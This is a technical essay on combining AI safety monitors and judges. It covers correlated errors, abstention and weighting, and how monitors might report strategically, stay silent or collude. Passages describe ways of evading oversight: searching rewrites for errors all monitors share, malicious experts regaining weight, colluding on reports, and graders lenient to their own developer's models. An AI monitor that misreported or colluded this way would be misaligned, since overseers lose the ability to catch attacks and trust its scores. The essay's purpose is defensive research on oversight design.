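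The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, using three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the majority label counts as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between items with low, moderate and high disagreement among people.

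To estimate what independent voting would achieve, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each answer for each correct answer, separately for the three levels of disagreement. A simulation then drew every judge's vote independently at those rates. A fourth test used RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two chatbot replies:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Independent voting | Shortfall in points |
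|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent.

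Hard items account for some of the correlation, because every judge does worse on them. Even ten human labels, drawn independently for each item, count as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But on MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in effective votes when items were grouped into three difficulty levels, and 13.5% with ten levels. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided 2.67 effective votes.

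Better aggregation methods closed little of the gap. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates the judges' accuracy from their agreement, raised AlphaNLI accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed 10.5% of the gap, the most of any stable method on any of the four datasets. On MNLI, the same method lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items closed less than 1% of the MNLI gap. Weights based on the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

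Choosing judges from different developers didn't help either. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the MNLI figure to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the figure, to 1.94.

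### From judges to safety monitors

Kohli's judges all do the same task and always vote, so applying the result to specialists that abstain is an inference. The $k$ in the formula should count only the monitors that score a given kind of input. Three of the four monitors scored the hospital script, so a correlation of 0.391 would leave 1.7 effective votes. A biology classifier and a cyber-misuse probe that never score the same conversation have no error correlation. Shared mistakes are most serious among monitors that score the same inputs, such as several general judges.

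In the test closest to safety monitoring, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and compared the models' labels with the majority of at least 50 human labels per comment. The 32 judges provided 1.68 effective votes. On Kohli's three language-inference tasks, a panel of 32 provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that many of the high-risk errors made by three-model ensembles were unanimous.

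Shared errors are also common across a much larger set of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

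Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer, even after accounting for shared developers, architectures and sizes. Replacing every monitor with a more accurate one could therefore make their remaining errors more alike. However, this measure of agreement doesn't carry over directly to monitors that say only "harmful" or "harmless", because two such monitors that are both wrong always give the same answer.

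A monitor can also share errors with the system it watches. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own developer. A code critic built from the same model as the assistant may likewise overlook the bugs that the assistant tends to write.

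### Errors that every monitor shares

Pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often a whole set of monitors fails together. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of attacks, and every pair misses 10% together, which is a correlation of 0.375. Both of these cases fit:

| Monitors that miss the attack | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly two | 30% | 0% |
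| All three | 0% | 10% |
| Missed if any flag is enough | 0% | 10% |
| Missed by majority vote | 30% | 10% |

In case A, the rule "flag if any monitor flags" catches every attack, while a majority vote does worse than one monitor alone. In case B, both rules miss 10% of attacks. A developer who knew only the error rates and pairwise correlations couldn't tell the two cases apart.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any set of three or more models and measures how much it matters. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The gap grew with the number of models, from nothing for two to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Because there were only 17 such failures, that factor could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4.

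If every monitor's verdict is wrong, any rule that picks one of those verdicts, such as a vote or a cascade, will also be wrong. Combining scores can still catch the attack, since several scores just below the flagging threshold can add up to a flag. But if every monitor scores an attack as harmless, catching it requires information from outside the set of monitors.

#### Why disagreement doesn't reveal them

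Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why the monitors' scores alone can't expose a shared error. Write judge $j$'s score for a reply as

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the reply's true quality, $c$ is an error common to all the judges and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own error. If these errors are independent, averaging $J$ judges leaves an error with variance

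$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Disagreement among the judges depends only on $u$, so it contains no information about $c$. If four judges all score a reply 0.8, its quality may be 0.8 with no shared error or 0.3 with a shared error of 0.5. Sending an input to a person when monitors disagree therefore catches their individual mistakes but not the ones they all make.

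Shared errors become more damaging when something searches for them. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by giving better answers. Suppose a system generates $K$ replies and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average's error has variance $v$ and no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the chosen reply's quality is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. With 32 replies, and measured in standard deviations of one judge's error, the limits are:

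| Judges | Correlation | Variance of the average's error | Limit on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 |

An attacker who rewrites a request many times and keeps the version with the lowest harm score is searching in the same way for errors the monitors share. All of this can happen without the monitors coordinating. The next section covers coordination.

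Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on mathematics problems, choosing the highest-scored of 32 answers each time. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge, and reduced the overstatement. Five other rules, including weights based on the correlations, showed no reliable difference from the plain average in how often they picked correct answers, but the test had little power to detect one because only 3% of the candidate answers were correct. In a separate test, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

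### How much abstention could recover

When a panel's majority vote is wrong, at least one member is often right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote would have reached that score if every model had abstained exactly where it was wrong.

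The achievable gain is much smaller. The majority vote failed on 48 questions. No model was right on five of them, and only one to three of the 15 models were right on another 22. On the other 21, at least four models were right but lost the vote. Getting all 21 right would raise the majority vote's accuracy to 91.1%, barely above that of the best single model.

The wrong votes were also concentrated. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose $c$ models are right and $s$ choose the most popular wrong option, and that models abstain on a share $b$ of their right answers and a share $a$ of their wrong ones. On average, the right answer wins if

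$$c\,(1-b) > s\,(1-a)$$

If models give up 10% of their right answers, they need to abstain on this share of their wrong ones:

| Models right, of 15 | Models on the popular wrong option | Share of wrong answers to abstain on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 64% |
| 2 | 11 | 84% |

Models' confidence is rarely this informative. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On six of the seven sets of graded judgments, the models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.78. If confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, a model that abstains on 10% of its right answers also abstains on 42% of its wrong ones at an AUC of 0.78, and on 29% at 0.70. Abstaining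 at these rates could correct some close votes on the legal questions, but not those where most models were wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested cascades in which a decision model passed its least confident verdicts to a language-model judge. With small, fast judges as the second stage, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the threshold on the test data. The main benefit was cost, since most cascades that matched the best language-model judge cost less than half as much.

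The second stage helped so little partly because it made the same mistakes as the first. On the decision model Jev's most confident errors, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. People had disagreed about most of these items, so some of these "errors" may reflect doubtful labels. Jev's design differs from the judges', but that wasn't enough to make it fail on different items. The Gemini cascade from the section on abstention had an advantage because its probe and language model were weak on different kinds of attack.

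Another approach is to predict from the question alone which model should answer. Chen tried four such methods on 15 models. The best method captured 9% of the possible gain over always using the best model, which is within the range of chance. Two of the methods did worse than making no choice.

The 98.4% also makes the panel look more knowledgeable than it is. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Chen tested the effect of answer options with 79 science questions. Each question was answered correctly by at least one model in multiple-choice form, but all the models failed on ten questions when they had to write their own answers. The figure means even less for yes-or-no monitors, since a monitor that flags everything is "right" on every attack.

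Specialist monitors may gain more from abstaining than these legal models did. The models ranked in largely the same order in all ten areas of law, so none was a specialist that the others could have deferred to. Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes did specialize by type of deception, so abstaining on other types could help them more.

Two of the ten hardest legal questions referred to a resolution that the models hadn't received. A simple check for missing documents would make every model abstain on those two, so the questions would go to a person instead of getting a confident wrong answer.

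### Choosing and weighting monitors that overlap

The first step is to measure missed attacks separately from false positives, because an overall error correlation mostly reflects harmless traffic and the two kinds of error can behave differently. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of attack, and most of their false positives came from only one or two of the five. That favors combining the models, but it doesn't show whether they miss the same attacks.

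Suppose a developer has 200 labelled attacks, of which the cyber-misuse probe misses 50, and wants to add a second monitor with the same false-positive rate. Candidate A misses 40 attacks, 32 of which the probe also misses. Candidate B misses 60, 15 of which the probe also misses. Candidate A is more accurate alone, but the probe and A together miss 32 attacks, while the probe and B together miss only 15.

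General measures of diversity can hide shared mistakes. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined combinations of 30 models and found that one such measure, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, was almost the same as their average error rate. When Kim controlled for accuracy, shared failures were the part that still predicted how much voting helped, though only modestly. A majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of the combinations.

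The developer should also count the attacks that the whole set misses, since that number can't be calculated from pairwise figures. If the set misses none of 300 independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 1% for attacks of that kind. It helps to count the attacks on which every monitor abstained separately from those that every monitor passed as harmless.

Labelling errors inflate these figures. If ten of the 200 "attacks" are really harmless, good monitors will all pass them and so appear to share a miss rate of 5%. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the reference score has the same effect on numerical scores, and that a second reference can remove it. The developer measures one monitor's errors against the first reviewer's scores and the other monitor's errors against the second reviewer's. The noise then cancels if the reviewers' errors are independent of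 each other and of the monitors' errors.

Differences in inputs and training are a better guide to choosing new monitors than differences in company name. As with Anthropic's pairing of a probe and a text classifier, *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found that varied monitors work better together than repeated copies of one monitor. Neither kind of difference guarantees different failures, as Jev shows, so the final choice must still depend on how many misses the monitors share.

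A less accurate monitor can be worth including. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases, the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of how varied its errors were rose by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked among the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so gains on new items would probably be smaller.

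Finally, the combiner should discount monitors that repeat each other. For normally distributed scores with equal accuracy and the same correlation $r$ between every pair, among harmful and harmless inputs alike, the correct combined evidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)r}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}_i)$$

For correlations between 0 and 1, this lies between the plain sum and the average from the section on fixed weights. In that section's example of three monitors that each give a likelihood ratio of 10, a correlation of 0.391 lowers the combined ratio from 1,000 to 48. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the probability that the conversation being scored is harmful falls from 50% to 4.6%.

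Some pairs of real monitors are more correlated than others, and weights fitted to every pair were unstable in Kohli's tests. A simpler method is to group near-duplicates, such as two probes trained on the same data, and average their scores. The developer then estimates a likelihood ratio for that average and adds it to the others, so the group counts as one monitor.

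## Monitors that mislead or collude

Monitors that make the same mistakes can let an attack through without any coordination. In the logs, this can look the same as strategic reporting or collusion. A single monitor may report strategically, giving scores that serve some purpose other than accuracy, such as gaining weight in the combined signal or letting one kind of attack through. Several monitors may also collude with each other or with the system they watch.

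A linear probe can do neither unless someone tampers with its training data. A critic or a general judge is a language model, often related to the assistant it checks, and both its training and the text it reads can push its scores away from the truth. A builder can look for different signs of each problem:

| Problem | Why the attack gets through | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Every monitor finds the attack hard | The misses remain when each monitor runs in isolation |
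| Strategic reporting | One monitor's score or silence depends on what it stands to gain | Its accuracy or coverage drops on the inputs that matter most |
| Coordination | Scores depend on other monitors' scores, or on who wrote the output | The misses become rarer when the builder isolates the monitors or hides the author |

### What the regret bounds still guarantee

The SBayes theorem holds for any sequence of scores, so it covers all three problems. The combiner's total log loss exceeds an honest monitor's by at most $\ln N$ on the inputs that monitor scores, even if the other $N-1$ monitors all collude.

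Suppose one monitor is honest, 999 are not, and all start with equal weights. The limit on regret is 6.9. Each time the combiner gives an attack 0.1 when the honest monitor gave it 0.9, the regret grows by $\ln 9$, or 2.2, and the honest monitor's weight grows ninefold. After three such attacks, its weight has risen from 0.001 to 0.73, and the others can't hide a fourth. But they can regain weight by scoring easy inputs better than the honest monitor does, as the probe did in the earlier example with eleven inputs.

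The bound still offers little protection when no honest and competent monitor scores the action. If every specialist gives an attack a low score, so does every benchmark built from them, and the combiner can let the attack through without incurring any regret.

### Strategic silence

Under SBayes, a monitor that abstains incurs no loss and keeps its weight. This is fair to an honest specialist outside its domain, but it also lets a monitor avoid the loss for a miss by abstaining.

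Suppose the cyber-misuse probe and the general judge each have half the weight, and the system blocks anything above 0.5. An attack on a computer network arrives, and the judge gives it only 0.3. The result depends on what the probe does:

| Probe's output | Combined score | Attack blocked? | Probe's weight once a reviewer finds the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.625 | Yes | 76% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | No | 6% |
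| Silence | 0.3 | No | 50% |

Silence lets the attack through as surely as a false score does, and it costs the probe nothing.

One remedy is to assign each monitor a domain in advance and treat its silence there as a forecast equal to the domain's base rate. In the first section's data, 40 of the 2,000 conversations that the probe scored were attacks, so the base rate $b$ is 2%. The silent monitor still doesn't enter the combined forecast $\hat y$, because a score of 0.02 would drag it down. But after the outcome, the combiner multiplies the monitor's weight by

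$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{b}{\hat y}\right) \text{ if harmful,} \qquad \min\!\left(1, \frac{1-b}{1-\hat y}\right) \text{ if harmless}$$

In the example, the factor is 0.02/0.3. The probe's share of the weight falls from 50% to 6%, just as it would have if the probe had given 0.02. A silent monitor never ends up with more weight, relative to the monitors that speak, than it would have by giving the base rate. The total weight can't rise, so the $\ln N$ limit still holds for every monitor that always speaks in its domain. For the others, the limit rises by the sum of the charges.

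As a side effect, this also penalizes monitors that abstain because they are uncertain. Suppose the probe abstains on a range of scores where one conversation in five is harmful. Each attack in that range leaves the probe with a tenth of the weight it would have kept by giving 0.2, so two attacks leave it with a hundredth. A well-calibrated probe could avoid this by giving 0.2. But a monitor should abstain on an input unlike anything in its calibration data, and the penalty encourages it to give a score there too.

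A fairer version scores each kind of abstention by the rate of harm that audits have found for it, so "unsure" from this probe counts as 0.2. If the probe starts abstaining on more attacks, that rate rises, and its abstentions become stronger evidence of harm. Something other than the monitor also has to decide which inputs belong to its domain, because otherwise the monitor could always avoid a harm score by reporting "outside domain".

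### Malicious experts

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyzes deliberate sabotage by one of two experts. The honest expert gives the right answer, 0 or 1, with probability $\mu$. The malicious expert knows the true outcome and chooses its answers to maximize the forecaster's total loss. The forecaster predicts the weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the distance between that average and the outcome. It uses the standard multiplicative weights algorithm, which multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor $\epsilon$ after each wrong answer.

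If the malicious expert has to fix all its answers in advance, always being wrong is close to the best it can do. The forecaster's long-run loss per round is $1-\mu$, the honest expert's own error rate, so the malicious expert adds almost nothing. Etesami and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in concluding that multiplicative weights aren't robust, on the grounds that a naive malicious expert does almost as much harm as an optimal one.

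A malicious expert that can react to past rounds does better. Etesami and colleagues show how to compute its best strategy for $N$ rounds in time proportional to $N^3$. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, prove that even a simple strategy raises the long-run loss above $1-\mu$. With $\mu = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it works like this:

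1. When the two weights are equal, the malicious expert gives the wrong answer. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.55. Nine times in ten the honest expert is right, and the malicious expert's weight falls to 1/3.
2. At 1/3, the malicious expert gives the right answer every time, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.067. When the honest expert eventually makes a mistake, the weights become equal again.

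In the long run, the forecaster spends 10% of rounds in the first state and 90% in the second, so its average loss is 0.115 instead of 0.1. A harsher penalty makes this strategy more damaging, raising the average loss to 0.137 when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the long-run loss above $1-\mu^2$, which is 0.19 here.

This is consistent with the regret bounds. A fixed $\epsilon$ is a fixed learning rate, and the regret bound for exponential weights then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Bayraktar and colleagues show that a learning rate of $\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$ on round $t$ brings the long-run loss back to $1-\mu$. Their bound on the extra loss is about 118 over 10,000 rounds and 1,178 over a million. However, the weights then respond more slowly when an honest monitor's reliability changes.

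Saboteurs that coordinate can also divide up the work. Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta (2017), in *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, simulated an adversary that controls a tenth of the experts and sees the honest answers before choosing its own. Each round, some of its experts give the right answer to gain weight while the rest tip the vote the wrong way. With 1,000 experts, the saboteurs' total weight rose for about 11 rounds before falling. The number of rounds until the vote came out right grew roughly in proportion to the number of experts. The honest experts only guessed at random, so competent monitors would probably recover sooner.

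### When the feedback is dishonest

The results so far assume that the combiner learns the true outcome. In practice, outcomes may come from customers' complaints, contractors or AI graders, and some of these may be false. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, studies a learner that gets its feedback from many users, an unknown number of whom are dishonest. On each round:

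1. The learner sees which user the round belongs to.
2. It chooses one of several experts to follow.
3. The user reports the loss of every expert.

Honest users report the true losses, while the others can report anything and coordinate perfectly. The goal is for the learner's total loss on the honest users' rounds to be nearly as low as that of the best single expert on those rounds. For an oversight team, the experts are the monitors and the users are the sources of outcomes.

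Christiano's algorithm uses sleeping experts. Each expert has a filter that learns how awake the expert should be for each user, to make the expert's weight grow as fast as possible. If an expert would do well by being awake only for honest users, its filter learns to wake it for nearly those users alone. But no expert can keep beating the learner while awake, so no expert can have done much better than the learner on the honest users' rounds. A sleeping expert is assigned the learner's own loss. This rule can let a strategic monitor avoid blame, but here it protects a good monitor, because false reports about a sleeping expert leave its weight unchanged.

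In one version, the learner starts with a probability $\theta$ that each user is honest. If $h$ users are honest and $d$ are dishonest, the extra loss on the $T_H$ honest rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T_H\left(\ln N + h\ln\frac{1}{\theta} + d\ln\frac{1}{1-\theta}\right)}$$

Suppose four monitors get feedback from 1,000 sources, 50 of them dishonest, and each honest source reports 100 outcomes. With $\theta = 0.95$ and constants ignored, the bound is about 4,400 over 95,000 honest reports, or 0.046 per report. The bound stays the same even if the 50 dishonest sources send a million reports each, because the harm depends on the number of dishonest sources, not on how much false data they send.

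The bound can be much tighter if honest users connect mainly with each other and the learner has a record of which users are connected. For example, an oversight team might use the fact that two contractors work for the same firm. But Christiano proves that if the learner receives only the loss of the expert it followed, no robust algorithm can do much better in the worst case than letting every user learn alone.

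#### What participants still have to trust

In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considered a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. The paper's protocol gives any group of honest members nearly the payoff they would get by dealing only with each other. Over the first $k$ interactions per member, each dishonest member adds a loss of order $k^{2/3}$ at most, and no protocol can reduce this below order $k^{1/2}$. For 1,000 interactions, these bounds are 100 and about 32 times the largest possible payoff, ignoring constants. In the published version, Christiano (2016) emphasizes that the guarantee holds even if a large majority of members are malicious.

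The protocol still requires verifiable identities, messages that every member can read and a shared source of random numbers. Digital signatures and coin-flipping protocols can supply these, or members can trust a central party. Honest members also have to follow the protocol even when breaking it would benefit them. Because the potential damage grows with the number of dishonest members, an attacker who can create identities freely can do unlimited damage. A developer that collects feedback from AI graders should therefore count all copies of one grading model as a single source.

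### Rewarding honest scores

A monitor might misreport simply to gain weight. This matters if a developer trains or selects monitors according to the weight they earn.

SBayes can reward exaggeration. Suppose a monitor with 1% of the weight estimates a 20% chance of harm, while the other monitors' combined score is 0.1. If it reports 0.2, its expected weight after the outcome is 1.1%. If it reports 0.999, its expected weight is 1.8%, because although it will probably lose almost all its weight, it has a one in five chance of rising to 9%. If the developer rewards monitors for the logarithm of their weight instead of the weight itself, those with little weight have almost no incentive to exaggerate.

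Freeman, Pennock and colleagues show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that multiplicative weights with square loss have a similar fault. Suppose one of three equally weighted experts believes an event has a 50% chance, and the other two report 0%. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first expert maximizes its expected weight by reporting about 53.3%. Overstating the chance helps because the other two lose weight if the event happens, so accuracy in that case earns the first expert a larger share of the total weight.

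Freeman and colleagues fix this by making each weight change in proportion to the expert's loss. If $\ell_i$ is the expert's loss and $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average loss, the update is

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = p_i\,\big(1 - \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\big)$$

An expert now maximizes its expected weight by minimizing its expected loss. For a proper loss, such as square loss, that means reporting its true belief. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) makes the more general point that updates linear in the loss are truthful, unlike the usual online-learning updates. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 235 for four monitors and 10,000 rounds, compared with 83 for exponential weights.

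Honesty may not be worth that sacrifice. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a result that a standard algorithm already limits worthwhile misreports to order $1/\sqrt{T}$, about 0.01 over 10,000 rounds if the constant is near 1. The choice of loss function matters more. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, prove that with absolute loss and experts that seek credibility, no algorithm can make average regret shrink to zero.

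Freeman and colleagues' guarantee covers experts that care only about their weight on the next round. A monitor that plans further ahead might accept a loss now to gain more later. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first algorithm that keeps such experts truthful and still has vanishing average regret. Before each new round, the algorithm runs a fresh lottery over all past rounds. For each one, it picks an expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability $1/2 + \ell/4$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss on that round. The expert with the fewest points makes the next forecast. An expert minimizes its expected points in every future lottery by reporting honestly. The regret over $T$ rounds with $N$ experts is of order $\sqrt{TN}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

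The proof assumes that each expert believes the rounds are independent, including the other experts' reports. Monitors that react to each other's earlier scores violate this assumption. More fundamentally, all these rules work only on a monitor that acts to increase its weight. If someone has altered a monitor to let one particular attack through, reducing its weight afterwards won't prevent that attack.

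### Rules that colluding monitors cannot exploit

Rewarding each monitor separately for accuracy also creates a reason to collude. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give an example with three experts who forecast rain. Each one's reward is 1 minus the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

| Reports | Total reward if it rains | Total reward if it doesn't |
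|---|---|---|
| Honest: 40%, 50%, 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| Colluding: 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

If the experts all report their average belief, together they gain 0.14 whatever happens, and they can share the gain so that each is better off. This gain is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, so they gain most from colluding when they disagree most. Colluding also hides the disagreement, which an oversight team might have used to decide what to review, and makes it impossible to tell which expert is most accurate. Monitors have the same incentive, even without exchanging money, if a developer trains several of them together on their total reward.

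With two experts, the solution is to reward each one with its score minus the other's. The rewards then always add up to zero, so the two can't gain together. In larger groups, a fixed total stops everyone from gaining together, but some experts can still gain at the expense of the rest. The weights in SBayes have this weakness, since they always add up to 1.

Neyman and Roughgarden found a rule that stops groups of any size. With $m$ experts, expert $i$ receives

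$$s_i - (m-1)^2\, s_{-i} + \alpha\, q_{-i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the expert's own score, $s_{-i}$ is the score that the average of the other experts' reports would earn, $q_{-i}$ is the probability that average gives the actual outcome, and $\alpha$ can be any negative number. The last two terms don't depend on the expert's own report, so honesty is still best for an expert acting alone. The first two terms make a group's total depend only on the average of its reports, and the third ensures that changing this average lowers the total for at least one outcome. In the rain example, the average is 60% with or without collusion, so the gain disappears.

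The rule prevents only collusion that would raise the colluders' total reward whatever the outcome. Suppose two of three experts both believe that rain is 90% likely, and the third reports 50%. Under the formula, the two would get a higher total reward on average if they both reported 0%, because each expert's penalty for the others' accuracy is four times as large as the reward for its own. If two safety monitors shared their rewards, the rule would reward them for hiding an attack that both had detected. It is therefore a poor choice for training monitors that might coordinate.

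### Evidence from AI systems

The clearest evidence concerns leniency. As the previous section described, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models used as graders overrate other models, especially those from the same developer. Such graders also tend to prefer their own output to other text of similar quality. Neither finding demonstrates collusion. A critic may approve flawed code from its own model because it has the same blind spot, or because it favors familiar writing. A developer can separate these causes by giving the critic the same flawed code in different styles and with different author names. If the miss rate changes, the critic is responding to the style or the author name as well as to the flaw.

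Leniency might also spread from one monitor to another. A language model monitor with access to earlier verdicts could start passing bad outputs after another monitor passed similar ones without consequences. A builder can test for this before letting monitors share a log by comparing each monitor's miss rate with and without access to the others' verdicts.

### Defences

**Capping related monitors.** A builder can limit the joint weight of monitors that share a base model or training data. Suppose three related monitors give an attack a score of 0.05 each and an unrelated one gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.26. Capping the related monitors' joint weight at one third raises the score to 0.62, which is enough to block the attack.

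The cap gives the unrelated monitor the same power when it is wrong, so one bad score of 0.9 could block a harmless conversation. It also weakens the regret guarantee. If the best monitor belongs to the capped group, the combiner's loss can exceed that monitor's by up to about $\ln 3$, or 1.1, on every input, instead of by $\ln N$ in total. A cap is most useful for monitors related to the assistant, because their leniency is hardest to detect from agreement alone. If only related monitors score an input, the cap has no effect, and the system needs another check.

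Monitors that can't see each other's scores have fewer ways to coordinate, and a critic that doesn't know who wrote an output has less opportunity to favor its own model. The builder can also withhold past outcomes and current weights. This helps because, in the theory of malicious experts, the damaging strategy requires the expert to know when it has regained its weight. Without that information, the expert has to fix its answers in advance, and the long-run loss falls back to the honest expert's error rate. In practice, a language model may be able to infer some of the withheld information from its inputs.

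Separation can also make a critic miss an attack, because the critic may need the user's request or the assistant's earlier steps to recognize it. Constitutional Classifiers++ became harder to fool when its classifier could read the prompt and the reply together. The builder should therefore hide verdicts, weights and authorship before hiding any content.

**Auditing at random.** Human review of randomly chosen conversations is the only one of these defences that still works when every monitor colludes. It also provides the outcomes needed to penalise monitors for staying silent. The system should pick conversations after the monitors have given their verdicts, using random numbers that no monitor can see, and should include conversations on which every monitor agreed or stayed silent. Reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see any monitor's explanation, since a persuasive explanation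 could mislead them.

Audits are slow to expose rare collusion. If monitors let 100 attacks through and reviewers read 1% of conversations, the reviewers have a 37% chance of seeing none of the attacks.
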